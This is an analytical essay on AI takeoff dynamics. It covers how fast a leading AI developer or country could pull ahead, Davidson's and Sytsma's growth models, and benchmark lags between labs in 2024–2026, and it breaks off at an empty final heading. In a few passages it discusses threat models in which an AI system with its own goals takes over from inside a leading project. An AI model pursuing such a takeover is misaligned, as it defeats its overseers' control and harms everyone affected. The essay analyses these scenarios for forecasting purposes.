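Yudkowsky added that slow regulators might also make selling unprofitable. A project might have the technology for a true self-driving car but not get approval to sell it until after the world had ended. Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and everything that goes into data centres. Some countries might refuse to build these things, but he thought it improbable that all would. He also thought that AI could earn a few hundred billion dollars a year just from money that companies already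 spend on developing technology.

The longer a project has to hoard its technology, the further it falls behind one that sells. Suppose two projects start with the same amount of computing power. One sells its technology and doubles its computing power every year, while the other hoards and its computing power stays the same. After three years, the seller has eight times as much. Gan's model assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, so the seller's research would then be about 2.8 times as fast as the hoarder's. After six months, it would be only about 19% faster.

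A project could therefore sell for years and hoard only in the last few months, at little cost. This would be harder if incomes also doubled every few months. If the seller could double its computing power every two months, it would have eight times as much in six months. That would require chipmakers to expand production that quickly or other users to give up their chips.

### From companies to countries

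Christiano and Kokotajlo also disagreed about what drives AI research. Kokotajlo emphasised talented people talking to one another. Christiano thought that computing power, energy, data and other software mattered more, and would matter even more as AI became a larger part of the economy. Kokotajlo asked whether the project with the most computing power would then pull ahead for as long as its money lasted.

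Christiano replied that a project with more computing power than all the others combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending. He wrote that it would then be a "coalition of states" rather than a project. A project might have only a small share of the world's computing power but still more than any single rival. That lead would be decisive only if scale mattered enormously, and in that case investors would be passing up a fortune by not combining their resources. Christiano didn't rule this out, but he wanted an explanation for such a gigantic market failure.

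He then made his most important concession, agreeing that a great power could plausibly gain a technological lead over its rivals and eventually be able to beat them easily in a war. He also agreed that this would tend to take less and less time as economic and technological progress sped up.

This changes the dispute from whether a short lead could be decisive to who could have one. Christiano accepts that faster growth shortens the route to victory. His other arguments are mainly about why a company couldn't get far enough ahead of a world it trades with and depends on. They apply less to a major power, which already has a large share of the world's people, factories and weapons, and can raise money through taxes. Kokotajlo saw that their views were closer than they had seemed, and he also thought a decisive advantage was significantly more likely if a state was involved. But he still believed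 that a corporation, or an AI system acting on its own, could gain one.

Another reader of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that a small project has much further to grow than a large country. A project spending a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double nearly 17 times relative to everyone else to match the world's output. A country with a quarter of the world's output would have to double only twice. The reader therefore thought the 30-year lead in Kokotajlo's historical argument couldn't be applied to a company, because Kokotajlo had based it on some of the largest states.

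Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide to who can take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and ruled it within about three years. But Cortés had many thousands of local allies, and a smallpox epidemic had weakened his opponents.

Another reader noted that having one company 30 years ahead does not put a whole country 30 years ahead. The better comparison would be a single company sent back 30 years in time, which would know how to make much better products but would have to build them with the suppliers and machines of that earlier time.

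Christiano's scenario narrows the difference between companies and countries. In the 2021 chat, he said that Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and that in his scenario Google and its peers would be more like 10 to 20%. Since the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, these companies would together produce about 2.5 to 5% of it. That would leave them four or five doublings short of the whole world economy, though each company alone would be smaller.

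A later commenter on the 2019 discussion thought growth might be even more uneven. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, a few AI companies might grow 50 times as much as others, and one board member at a leading developer might have more control over the future than any company director has today.

Whether Christiano's concession is reassuring depends partly on what one is worried about. He gives good reasons to doubt that a small, secretive laboratory could suddenly overtake everyone. But Kokotajlo was mainly worried that an AI with its own goals would take over from inside the leading project, and that AI would have more resources if the project belonged to a government.

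### Twelve, six and three months

Christiano expects very short doublings himself. In his chat with Yudkowsky, he imagined AI making all of AI research twice as fast. The speed might then double again in just six months, and again in three. Later, he described AI research accelerating continuously, with doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months.

Christiano named only the first three doubling times. The table continues the pattern and shows what a lead of constant length would be worth, assuming that both developers follow the same hyperbolic curve and that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

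| Leader's next doubling of research speed takes | Months since the 12-month doubling began | Leader's multiple with a 3-month lead | Leader's multiple with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 12 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 18 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 6 weeks | 21 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 weeks | 22.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 11 days | 23.25 | 5 | 9 |

At the point where Christiano stopped, a leader six months ahead does research only twice as fast as the follower. After two more doublings, which would take four and a half months, the leader would do research five times as fast. A gradual takeoff can therefore turn an ordinary lead into a large one in under two years, although most of the increase comes in the last few months.

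Christiano's comparison with aeroplanes suggests that the lead would shrink. If it shrank in proportion to the doubling time, a six-month lead at the start would be less than six days by the last row, and the leader would still be only 1.25 times as fast. The difference between 1.25 and 9 depends entirely on how much the lead shrinks as research speeds up.

Christiano also thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and one day this changed. By then, AI would be much better than it had needed to be to start helping. A developer that began using it a few months before its rivals could gain a great deal in that time.

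### Christiano's revised odds

Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by his own test of world output, from 30% when he wrote the 2018 essay to 40–50% in a later comment. Nearly all of the new estimate came from scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. His probability for the kind of sudden leap Yudkowsky has in mind had fallen below 10%.

The same comment contains the simple model of human plus AI output, in which takeoff counts as slow if AI output grows by about threefold a year or less. Christiano thought it was already growing faster than that, but he expected other factors to slow takeoff. People and AI systems achieve more together than they would separately, so AI would start adding to growth well before it could replace people. One reader thought this effect would be small, because the parts of a job that people still do would hold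 back the rest.

Christiano thought the likelihood of a slow takeoff, by his test, depended largely on how much AI earned before it could transform the world. If its revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thought a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the likelihood would depend on how one valued speculative investments in AI.

This change brought Christiano only slightly closer to Yudkowsky. He had become less confident that growth would pass his test, but more confident that there would be no sudden jump. A developer with a few months' lead would be in much the same position whether takeoff fell just on the fast side of the boundary or just on the slow side.

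Progress in AI coding since 2021 has been faster than Christiano predicted. He suggested that tools such as OpenAI's Codex, then a new coding assistant, might quickly reach revenue of less than $10 million a year and then double it annually, which would have meant at most about $160 million after four doublings. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding tool Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. Yudkowsky had said he wouldn't be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it, so the result doesn't clearly favour him either. Coding assistants did improve through successive, increasingly useful versions, as Christiano expected, and several companies were selling them at the same time.

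## Economic growth models with a leader and followers

Christiano and Kokotajlo came closest to agreeing about large states, which might pull far enough ahead of their rivals to beat them easily in a war. In a 2025 post for Forethought, Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could reach such a position through economic growth alone. Sytsma's February 2026 RAND report models when a temporary lead in AI starts to reinforce itself. Both express the argument about leads in equations, which makes it easier to see what the conclusions depend on.

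### Size as a lead in time

Davidson begins with countries that neither trade nor copy one another. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work and build more of themselves, he expects growth to become faster and faster, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. Each country follows the same equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the country's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k is the same constant for every country. A country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output. American output is about eight times British output, so on Davidson's curve the American economy would grow about eight times as fast as the British one, and its share of their combined output would approach 100%.

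The table shows two countries on this curve. The larger starts with an output of 150 and grows at 3% a year, and the smaller starts with 100 and grows at 2%.

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share | Larger country's next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 60% | 17 years |
| 16.7 | 300 | 150 | 67% | 8 years |
| 25 | 600 | 200 | 75% | 4 years |
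| 30 | 1,500 | 250 | 86% | 20 months |
| 33 | 15,000 | 294 | 98% | 2 months |

The smaller country takes 16.7 years to reach 150, where the larger one began. It reaches 300 in year 33.3, again 16.7 years after the larger country. The lag stays constant because 1/Y falls by k every year in both countries, so the difference between the two reciprocals never changes. A difference in size on this curve is therefore equivalent to a fixed difference in time, and the earlier formula for a lead in hyperbolic growth applies.

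The length of the larger country's lead depends on how fast the countries are already growing. If it had the same 60% share but started at 30% growth a year, its lead would be only 20 months. The starting growth rate doesn't change how much the country has to grow to reach 99% of the combined output. Starting from 60%, it has to grow about 200-fold. A country that starts with 51% has to grow about 2,400-fold, and one that starts with 75% only about 50-fold.

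Davidson gives the example of a country that is 50% larger than its rival and so, at 3% growth, about 14 years ahead. He writes that if output eventually doubled every two years, the leader would be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. That is right if two-year doublings continue for 14 years. But on his hyperbolic curve, when the leader's next doubling takes two years, it is only about five times as large as its rival. It has 99% of the output only when its next doubling takes about a month. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks, so his conclusion can still hold, but it requires much faster growth than in his example.

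The equation also assumes that larger economies grow faster, which isn't generally true today. In a Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the idea that a country with twice its rival's output could be 30 years ahead technologically, since countries have recently taken about that long to double their output. The same reasoning would put the United States about 90 years ahead of Britain, but it isn't, because British companies trade with American ones and use much the same technology. The equation fits only countries that have stopped sharing technology with one another, and most of the objections Davidson considers are about whether that could happen.

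### Trade and the need for a majority

If countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, it couldn't outgrow the other countries combined, because they could trade among themselves and would start with three times its output. Davidson concludes that to outgrow the rest of the world, a leader needs more than half of world output, alone or together with its trading partners.

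This threshold applies when everyone gets the new technology at the same time. If better AI made k more than three times as high in the United States as elsewhere, the United States could start with a quarter of world output and still outgrow the rest of the world for as long as that advantage lasted. A lead in AI of a few months could therefore matter in this model by helping a country reach a majority of world output.

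Davidson thinks it quite plausible that the United States would reach the threshold of half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If AI raised American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States just over 70% of the total. The same increase would take China from a fifth to two-thirds. The comparison with Britain is generous because a good part of Britain's rise came before it industrialised. On standard estimates, Britain already had nearly 3% of world output in 1700, so the later increase was closer to threefold. An increase of that size would take the United States to about half.

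An alliance could also have a majority of world output. Davidson puts the United States at about 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%, which adds up to 50.5%. South Korea and other allies would add a few points, but the bloc would still lose its majority if the European Union left.

Cutting off trade would reduce output, since no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of the total, and he thinks a few weeks of slower growth might seem a minor sacrifice for dominance. On his curve, regaining the lost output takes about four times as long as the next doubling would have taken. That is four weeks if the economy was about to double in a week, but four years if it was about to double in a year. A sudden break would therefore do far more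 damage early in a takeoff, and Davidson considers a gradual separation more plausible.

### Copying

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection about diffusion. The leader has to discover new technology, while other countries can copy it, as Japan and China did when they grew quickly in the twentieth century. On his curve, a country with two-thirds of the leader's output grows two-thirds as fast, so copying has to add the remaining third of the leader's growth rate to stop the gap from widening. That is one percentage point if the leader grows at 3% a year. If the leader's next doubling takes a month, copying would have to add growth at a rate that, by itself, would multiply the follower's output about sevenfold in a year.

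He expects a lot of copying by default. AI needs workers, factories and raw materials to be useful, and most of these are outside whichever country leads. In his example, American AI systems direct German workers in German factories to build robots, which then build the next generation of robots there. If several American AI companies compete for the business, the German companies might keep most of the gains.

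A government could ban such deals, but this would make its country poorer in the short run. The companies would have little reason to hold back, because they don't bear the loss when foreigners learn from a sale and the seller's country ends up with a smaller share of future output. Davidson therefore thinks that only a strongly coordinated leader would manage to block diffusion. This leader might be a small group that had staged a coup and used obedient AI systems to run the government, or an American-led bloc that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries and extended its existing export controls on AI chips.

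In the comments, Kokotajlo repeated his argument that leaks and copying wouldn't speed up as much as research. He also expected leaks to become rarer once AI systems replaced the people who knew the secrets. Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention but not copying, since a copier starts with more clues.

Kokotajlo was imagining followers as people trying to understand a superintelligence's work, while Davidson was imagining countries with powerful AI of their own. Kokotajlo accepted that if followers had AI as good as the leader's, copying might speed up almost as much as invention. Davidson estimated that in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He agreed that copying could plausibly be too slow in that case. How well diffusion protects followers therefore depends partly on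 how far behind they are.

### Precedent and Davidson's conclusion

The last objection is that a majority that outgrows everyone else sets a dangerous precedent. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a determined leader. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, and if the leader is a single country, its government can prevent part of the economy from breaking away. A bloc might also use AI to make binding promises not to split, or simply take the risk.

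Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only under demanding conditions. It must have more than half of world output, alone or as part of a bloc, and be willing to give up some output in the short term. It must also be well coordinated internally and try hard to prevent diffusion. He is unsure whether diffusion would stop the United States or an American-led bloc from passing 90% of world output. His analysis deliberately leaves out intervention by force from other countries.

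A leader could also take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could become vastly richer. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could seize much more than 60% of these resources. But even a share proportional to its output would preserve a country's lead. A country with 90% of world output when expansion into space began could take 90% of the new resources and keep them after its rivals caught up technologically.

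### A company with a trillion dollars of machines

Davidson thinks a single company is unlikely to outgrow the world, but he finds it "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research first, then protecting its lead by buying up most AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control almost all of the world's cognitive work. But production also takes machines and buildings, so the company would have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up.

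Davidson values everyone else's physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times the world's annual output. Even spending $1 trillion a year, the company couldn't buy enough of it. It would need factories and robots that could build more of themselves. He generously assumes that it already has $1 trillion of these and nine more months before it loses its monopoly. If they double every month, they will be worth $512 trillion by then, more than everyone else's capital.

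The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double in about a year just after AI could do all human work. At that pace, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion. Binder's newer estimate from American industrial data is also about a year.

The machines wouldn't have to double every month from the start. One reader calculated that $1 trillion could still grow to $512 trillion in nine months if the machines started at a rate of one doubling every 2.4 months and that rate doubled with every three doublings of capital.

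Davidson later added a note to the post saying that the calculation should start just after a software intelligence explosion. He had assumed that the company's time would run out when rivals first had AI that could do all human work. But if the company's software was still improving rapidly at that point, its AI would remain far better than theirs until its software levelled off and theirs caught up. The company would therefore have much more powerful AI and more time for experiments with robots. This makes monthly doublings more plausible, and so raises the odds that the company succeeds.

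In the comments, Davidson suggested that the most likely successful scenarios had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital and machines that doubled monthly by the end of the software explosion. If the machines kept doubling monthly, the company would have only $16 trillion of capital after six months. With the acceleration the reader described, its capital would pass $400 trillion in about four months. Davidson expected some acceleration but said he would still bet against the company.

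### A six-month head start in industry

Kokotajlo went further, writing that if takeoff was as fast as in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead could be enough for China, or perhaps even Israel, to outgrow the rest of the world, provided there was no war or trade embargo. He expects industrial growth to begin while AI software is still improving. By the time the followers had comparable AI, the leader might already have more than half of world output, weighted by its usefulness for further growth. It could then stop trading with them and keep growing faster.

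Davidson answered that if software levels off first and industry takes many more years to expand, followers will get equally good AI before most of the industrial growth happens. He agreed that the leader would win if it had more than half of the world's useful physical capital within six months of software levelling off. But he thought it was hard to know whether capital would be doubling in under three months by then.

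The table shows how fast different leaders would have to grow to match everyone else before their lead ran out, assuming everyone else does not grow. The figures for countries are shares of output, and the company's is its share of physical capital.

| Leader | Starting share | Doublings needed | Time for each doubling with a 6-month lead | Time for each doubling with a 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
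| United States | 25% | 1.6 | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| China | 20% | 2 | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| Israel | about 0.5% | 7.6 | 24 days | 12 days |
| Company with $1 trillion of capital | 0.25% | 8.6 | 21 days | 11 days |

With one-year doublings, a six-month lead would take the United States from 25% to 32% of world output and China from 20% to 26%. A lead of a few months is therefore enough only if industrial doublings are already much shorter than the initial doublings Davidson and Binder expect. Doublings would have to take a few months for a large country and a few weeks for a small country or a company.

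Kokotajlo called the industrial growth in *AI 2027* his "extremely unconfident best guess". He put the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build something like microscopic robots in under three months at between 5% and 50%. He also withdrew a version of his Israeli example in which Israel had 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, because he thought the Americans would catch up quickly. He needed to assume that the follower really would take six months.

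Davidson also expected existing companies to slow the leader down. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML or outbid it for its suppliers' products. Davidson replied that working around ASML would still take many months, which would use up much of a six-month lead.

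Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about why a whole country would benefit. An AI company would have good reasons to trade with companies worldwide. Davidson argued that its government would have to restrict that trade to keep the gains at home, unless the company outgrew everyone by itself. Kokotajlo imagined the company and its government cooperating closely, but thought the company might not need that cooperation.

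### When a lead reinforces itself

Sytsma models only two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them rather than who has a majority. Sytsma measures each gap as a logarithm, so zero means equality and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. In the equations below, x is the gap in the quality of AI technology, z is the gap in how widely the economy uses AI, h is the gap in hardware and y is the gap in income.

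dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a temporary head start. Each λ determines how a gap changes by itself. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks as the follower catches up, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, as in an intelligence explosion.

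The other terms link the gaps to one another. The leader learns from using AI widely (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ), while a shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can use AI (τ). Income depends on technology, the use of AI and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. Capital adjusts quickly to differences in productivity in one version of the model and slowly in another.

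When hardware is plentiful, the leader's advantage fades after the head start if λx + λz is negative and λx·λz is greater than β·ρ. If either condition fails, even a very small lead keeps growing. Sytsma calls any lead that keeps growing a decisive economic advantage, so a large lead that is shrinking doesn't count.

Sytsma always makes λz negative, so any positive λx makes the lead grow. But the lead can also grow without an intelligence explosion. If the gaps in technology and use would each halve in five years on their own, λx·λz is about 0.02, and values of 0.15 for both β and ρ are enough to outweigh it. The lead then grows because the leader uses AI more widely, learns from this, and improves its technology faster than the follower can copy it.

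When hardware is short and capital adjusts quickly, a lead that would otherwise fade can grow if β·μ is greater than λx·(λh + μ). The leader then spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it use AI more widely and learn more. A shortage can also help the follower. In one of Sytsma's examples, the conditions imply that the lead would grow if hardware were plentiful but shrink if it were short.

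Slow investment in ordinary capital delays the growth of the income gap. If hardware is plentiful, it can't prevent it.

### Sytsma's simulations

No one has good estimates of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. This is how long the leader's outside advantages last, which isn't the same as its lead in clock time. With average values and before any feedback, a three-month head start puts the leader about 13% ahead in technology, use and hardware.

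The table shows the percentage of simulations with each result after 20 years.

| Head start | Ordinary capital adjusts | Lead fades | Lead grows, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | quickly | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | slowly | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | quickly | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | slowly | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
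| 12 months | quickly | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | slowly | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | quickly | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | slowly | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

The length of the head start hardly affects whether the lead grows, but it affects how large the income gap becomes within 20 years. In the middle group of simulations, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years.

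Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware produced 80 of the others, and learning from use alone produced two. Simulations with an intelligence explosion typically took about ten years to reach the gap, though Sytsma reports that some took only three. Those without one typically took about 14.5 years. A 100-fold gap after ten years means that the leader's income doubled relative to the follower's about every 18 months, which is much slower than the monthly doublings in Davidson's company example.

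These percentages shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew λx at random between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the values were positive, and every positive value makes the lead grow. Roughly 2,500 simulations would have had a positive value, and 78% of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about one in twenty of the other 1,500 or so. The finding that about half of all simulations ended in extreme dominance therefore results mostly from the range chosen for λx, and there is little evidence about what that range should be.

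The top of the range comes from estimates of a software intelligence explosion. Sytsma assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as an advantage for the leader. Together, these assumptions imply that the technology gap grows by about 0.5 a year. But λx multiplies the existing gap, so a value of 0.5 gives that growth only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the followers'. For smaller leads, the gap grows more slowly in the model than the assumptions imply.

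Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. In the cases without an intelligence explosion, strong measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented a 100-fold gap 93% of the time, and weak measures 30% of the time. In the cases with one, strong measures worked only 12% of the time, or about 25% if the follower acted much earlier. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but force made a large difference in the cases without an intelligence explosion.

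Other limits also affect the model's conclusions. It leaves out third countries, which could ally against the leader or sell it what it needs. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and does what its operators intend, and the model measures income rather than military or political power. Its parameters also stay the same however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would end in a very large but finite gap.

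### How the two verdicts compare

Davidson thinks a leader probably needs a majority of world output and a determined effort to stop others from copying it. In Sytsma's model, the leader needs neither, because a small lead can grow even while technology spreads. The conclusions differ partly because Sytsma's model does not include a rest of the world that could form a larger trading bloc, and Davidson's equation has no separate terms for learning from use or reinvestment in AI hardware.

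Both still depend on whether the leader's feedback is stronger than diffusion. On Davidson's curve, a small percentage lead grows at the same rate as the economy. If we add Sytsma's kind of diffusion to Davidson's equation, copying shrinks the lead at a separate rate, so the lead starts to widen when the economy's doubling time becomes shorter than the time copying alone would need to halve it.

If copying halves the gap between leader and followers in five years, as in Sytsma's example, a one-year doubling time is easily short enough for the lead to grow. If copying halves the gap in six and a half months, as Gan assumes for illustration, the lead shrinks until the economy's doubling time falls below six and a half months. If AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up growth, which Davidson considers possible when followers also have good AI, the leader may not pull away even with very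 short doubling times.

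## How far apart AI developers are today and how followers catch up

In the growth models, a lead lasts only if the leader improves faster than its followers can copy it. Researchers can't measure those speeds before a takeoff happens, but they can measure how far apart developers are now and how long followers take to reach a level the leader has already passed.

### The leading laboratories

Many of the measurements come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The score accounts for each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

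On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. It scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter two days later, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November, Epoch AI had found that another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was roughly level with it. Epoch AI calculated that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is normally about four months of progress. OpenAI must already have had most of the improvement when Anthropic took the lead, because it can't have done four months of research in eight days.

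Which laboratory is ahead also depends on the field. In Lee's comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, with 166 points against 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. But on software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. If AI research is mostly programming, the software score may matter more for takeoff.

Differences this small are hard to measure. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as new results come in, and by November it had raised GPT-6 Astra's from 166 to 169. At the usual pace, a three-point gain takes two and a half months.

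A high score also doesn't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two leading models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### How long a leader stays first

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year from March 2023. The second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay in first place was about seven weeks.

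The seven weeks apply to models, not developers. A developer can hold the lead for longer by replacing its own record-holder, as OpenAI often did. On the scores that Epoch AI published with its analysis of the trend, an OpenAI model was in first place for all but 39 days of the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026. Google led twice in that period, for about two weeks and about three weeks. The margins were sometimes tiny, and on an earlier version of the scores Google also led a third time, in February 2026.

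The time rivals took to match a particular model is more informative. The table shows this for seven OpenAI models, using the same scores. The last column covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| OpenAI model | Released | Months until another developer's model scored higher | Months until an open-weight model scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 11.6 | 16.3 |
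| o1-preview | September 2024 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 1.5 | none by early August 2026 |

Since 2024, OpenAI's nearest rival has usually needed three or four months to catch up, which supports the common assumption that leading developers are a few months apart. But slightly different scores would change some of these figures a lot. xAI came within a fifth of a point of o3 after less than three months, and Anthropic within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro after eight weeks.

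### Open-weight models and the meaning of "four months"

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and eight points behind the best closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening of the gap from its previous estimate, made in October 2025, of three months and about seven points.

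The two figures for 2026 seem inconsistent. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap equals just under seven months, not four. The 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points equals six to just over nine months.

Epoch AI's method for calculating the lag explains this. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To test for significance, Epoch AI repeatedly draws random samples of the benchmark results and recalculates the scores. The open model counts as having plausibly caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples.

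This test is lenient, since a model can pass it while probably still being worse. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Most of the remaining difference probably arises because model releases raise the record in jumps. On 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 151.6 points. The best closed model had 159.4. The closed record passed Kimi's score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. That makes the lag a little over six months. But the record had been around 150 since August, so the level Kimi matched was already about three months old by mid-November. A smooth trend line rises between releases, so it reaches Kimi's score earlier and produces a longer lag.

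The four-month figure is how far back one has to look to find closed models that are not clearly better, and the seven-month figure is roughly how long the frontier takes to gain eight points. Both approaches are reasonable, but seven months is the better choice for calculations about a lead because they treat progress as a smooth curve.

The gap could be longer than even seven months for two reasons. First, some leading models never get a score because their developers don't release them or outsiders haven't tested them enough. Second, open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. In 2026 they were around eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, compared with four to six on public ones. Some of that difference may come from how the models are tested. Testers often run open models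 through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score.

### Chinese and American models

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between China and the United States looks similar. That gap came into dispute in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12.

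In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) argues that these results were a poor basis for saying China had caught up. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or the ability to act as an agent, and none tested long documents or serious mathematics. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. But Kimi K3 was at the frontier in writing efficient code for AI chips, a skill that directly helps AI research.

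The analyst distinguishes between the time since the leader was at the follower's current level and the time until the follower will reach the leader's current level. By the first measure, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, where it scored between two OpenAI models from February and March. Trend lines through all the leading Chinese and American models gave a lag of about six months. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that gives more weight to agents and short programming tasks.

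The forward-looking lag was longer. Anthropic's most capable model at the time, Mythos Preview, would have scored about 161. The two fastest-improving Chinese developers would reach that level almost nine months after Anthropic announced the model if their past trends continued, with a range of roughly six and a half to twelve and a half months.

If developers followed the same curve, the two lags would be equal. The forward lag is longer here partly because it starts from a model that Anthropic had released only to selected users, while the backward lag compares public models. The forward lag is also a forecast, which would be wrong if Chinese developers sped up or American developers began to share less.

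### What public releases hide

Mythos Preview shows how large the hidden part of a lead can be. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and released Fable 5, a publicly available model with about the same score, on 9 June. Anthropic could therefore use a model of this level in its own research three and a half months before the public had one.

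On 24 February, the best public model had about 156 points and the best open-weight model about 148. The visible gap was eight points, or seven months at the usual pace. If Anthropic's internal version was already as good as the one it announced in April, which isn't certain, the real gap was about 13 points, or 11 months.

The same reasoning doesn't show that Anthropic was far ahead of OpenAI, which might also have had a better model than it had released. The eight days between Fable 5.2 and the news about GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that laboratories do sometimes have better models than they have released. Public scores can therefore make the gap between two secretive laboratories look too large or too small. They are more likely to understate the gap between secretive laboratories and companies that release their best models quickly.

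Hidden models will matter more if AI takes over AI research, because a model can speed up its owner's research long before anyone else sees it. The analyst scaling01 adds that American laboratories test their models for safety much more thoroughly, which could hide another month of their lead.

### How many doublings the gaps contain

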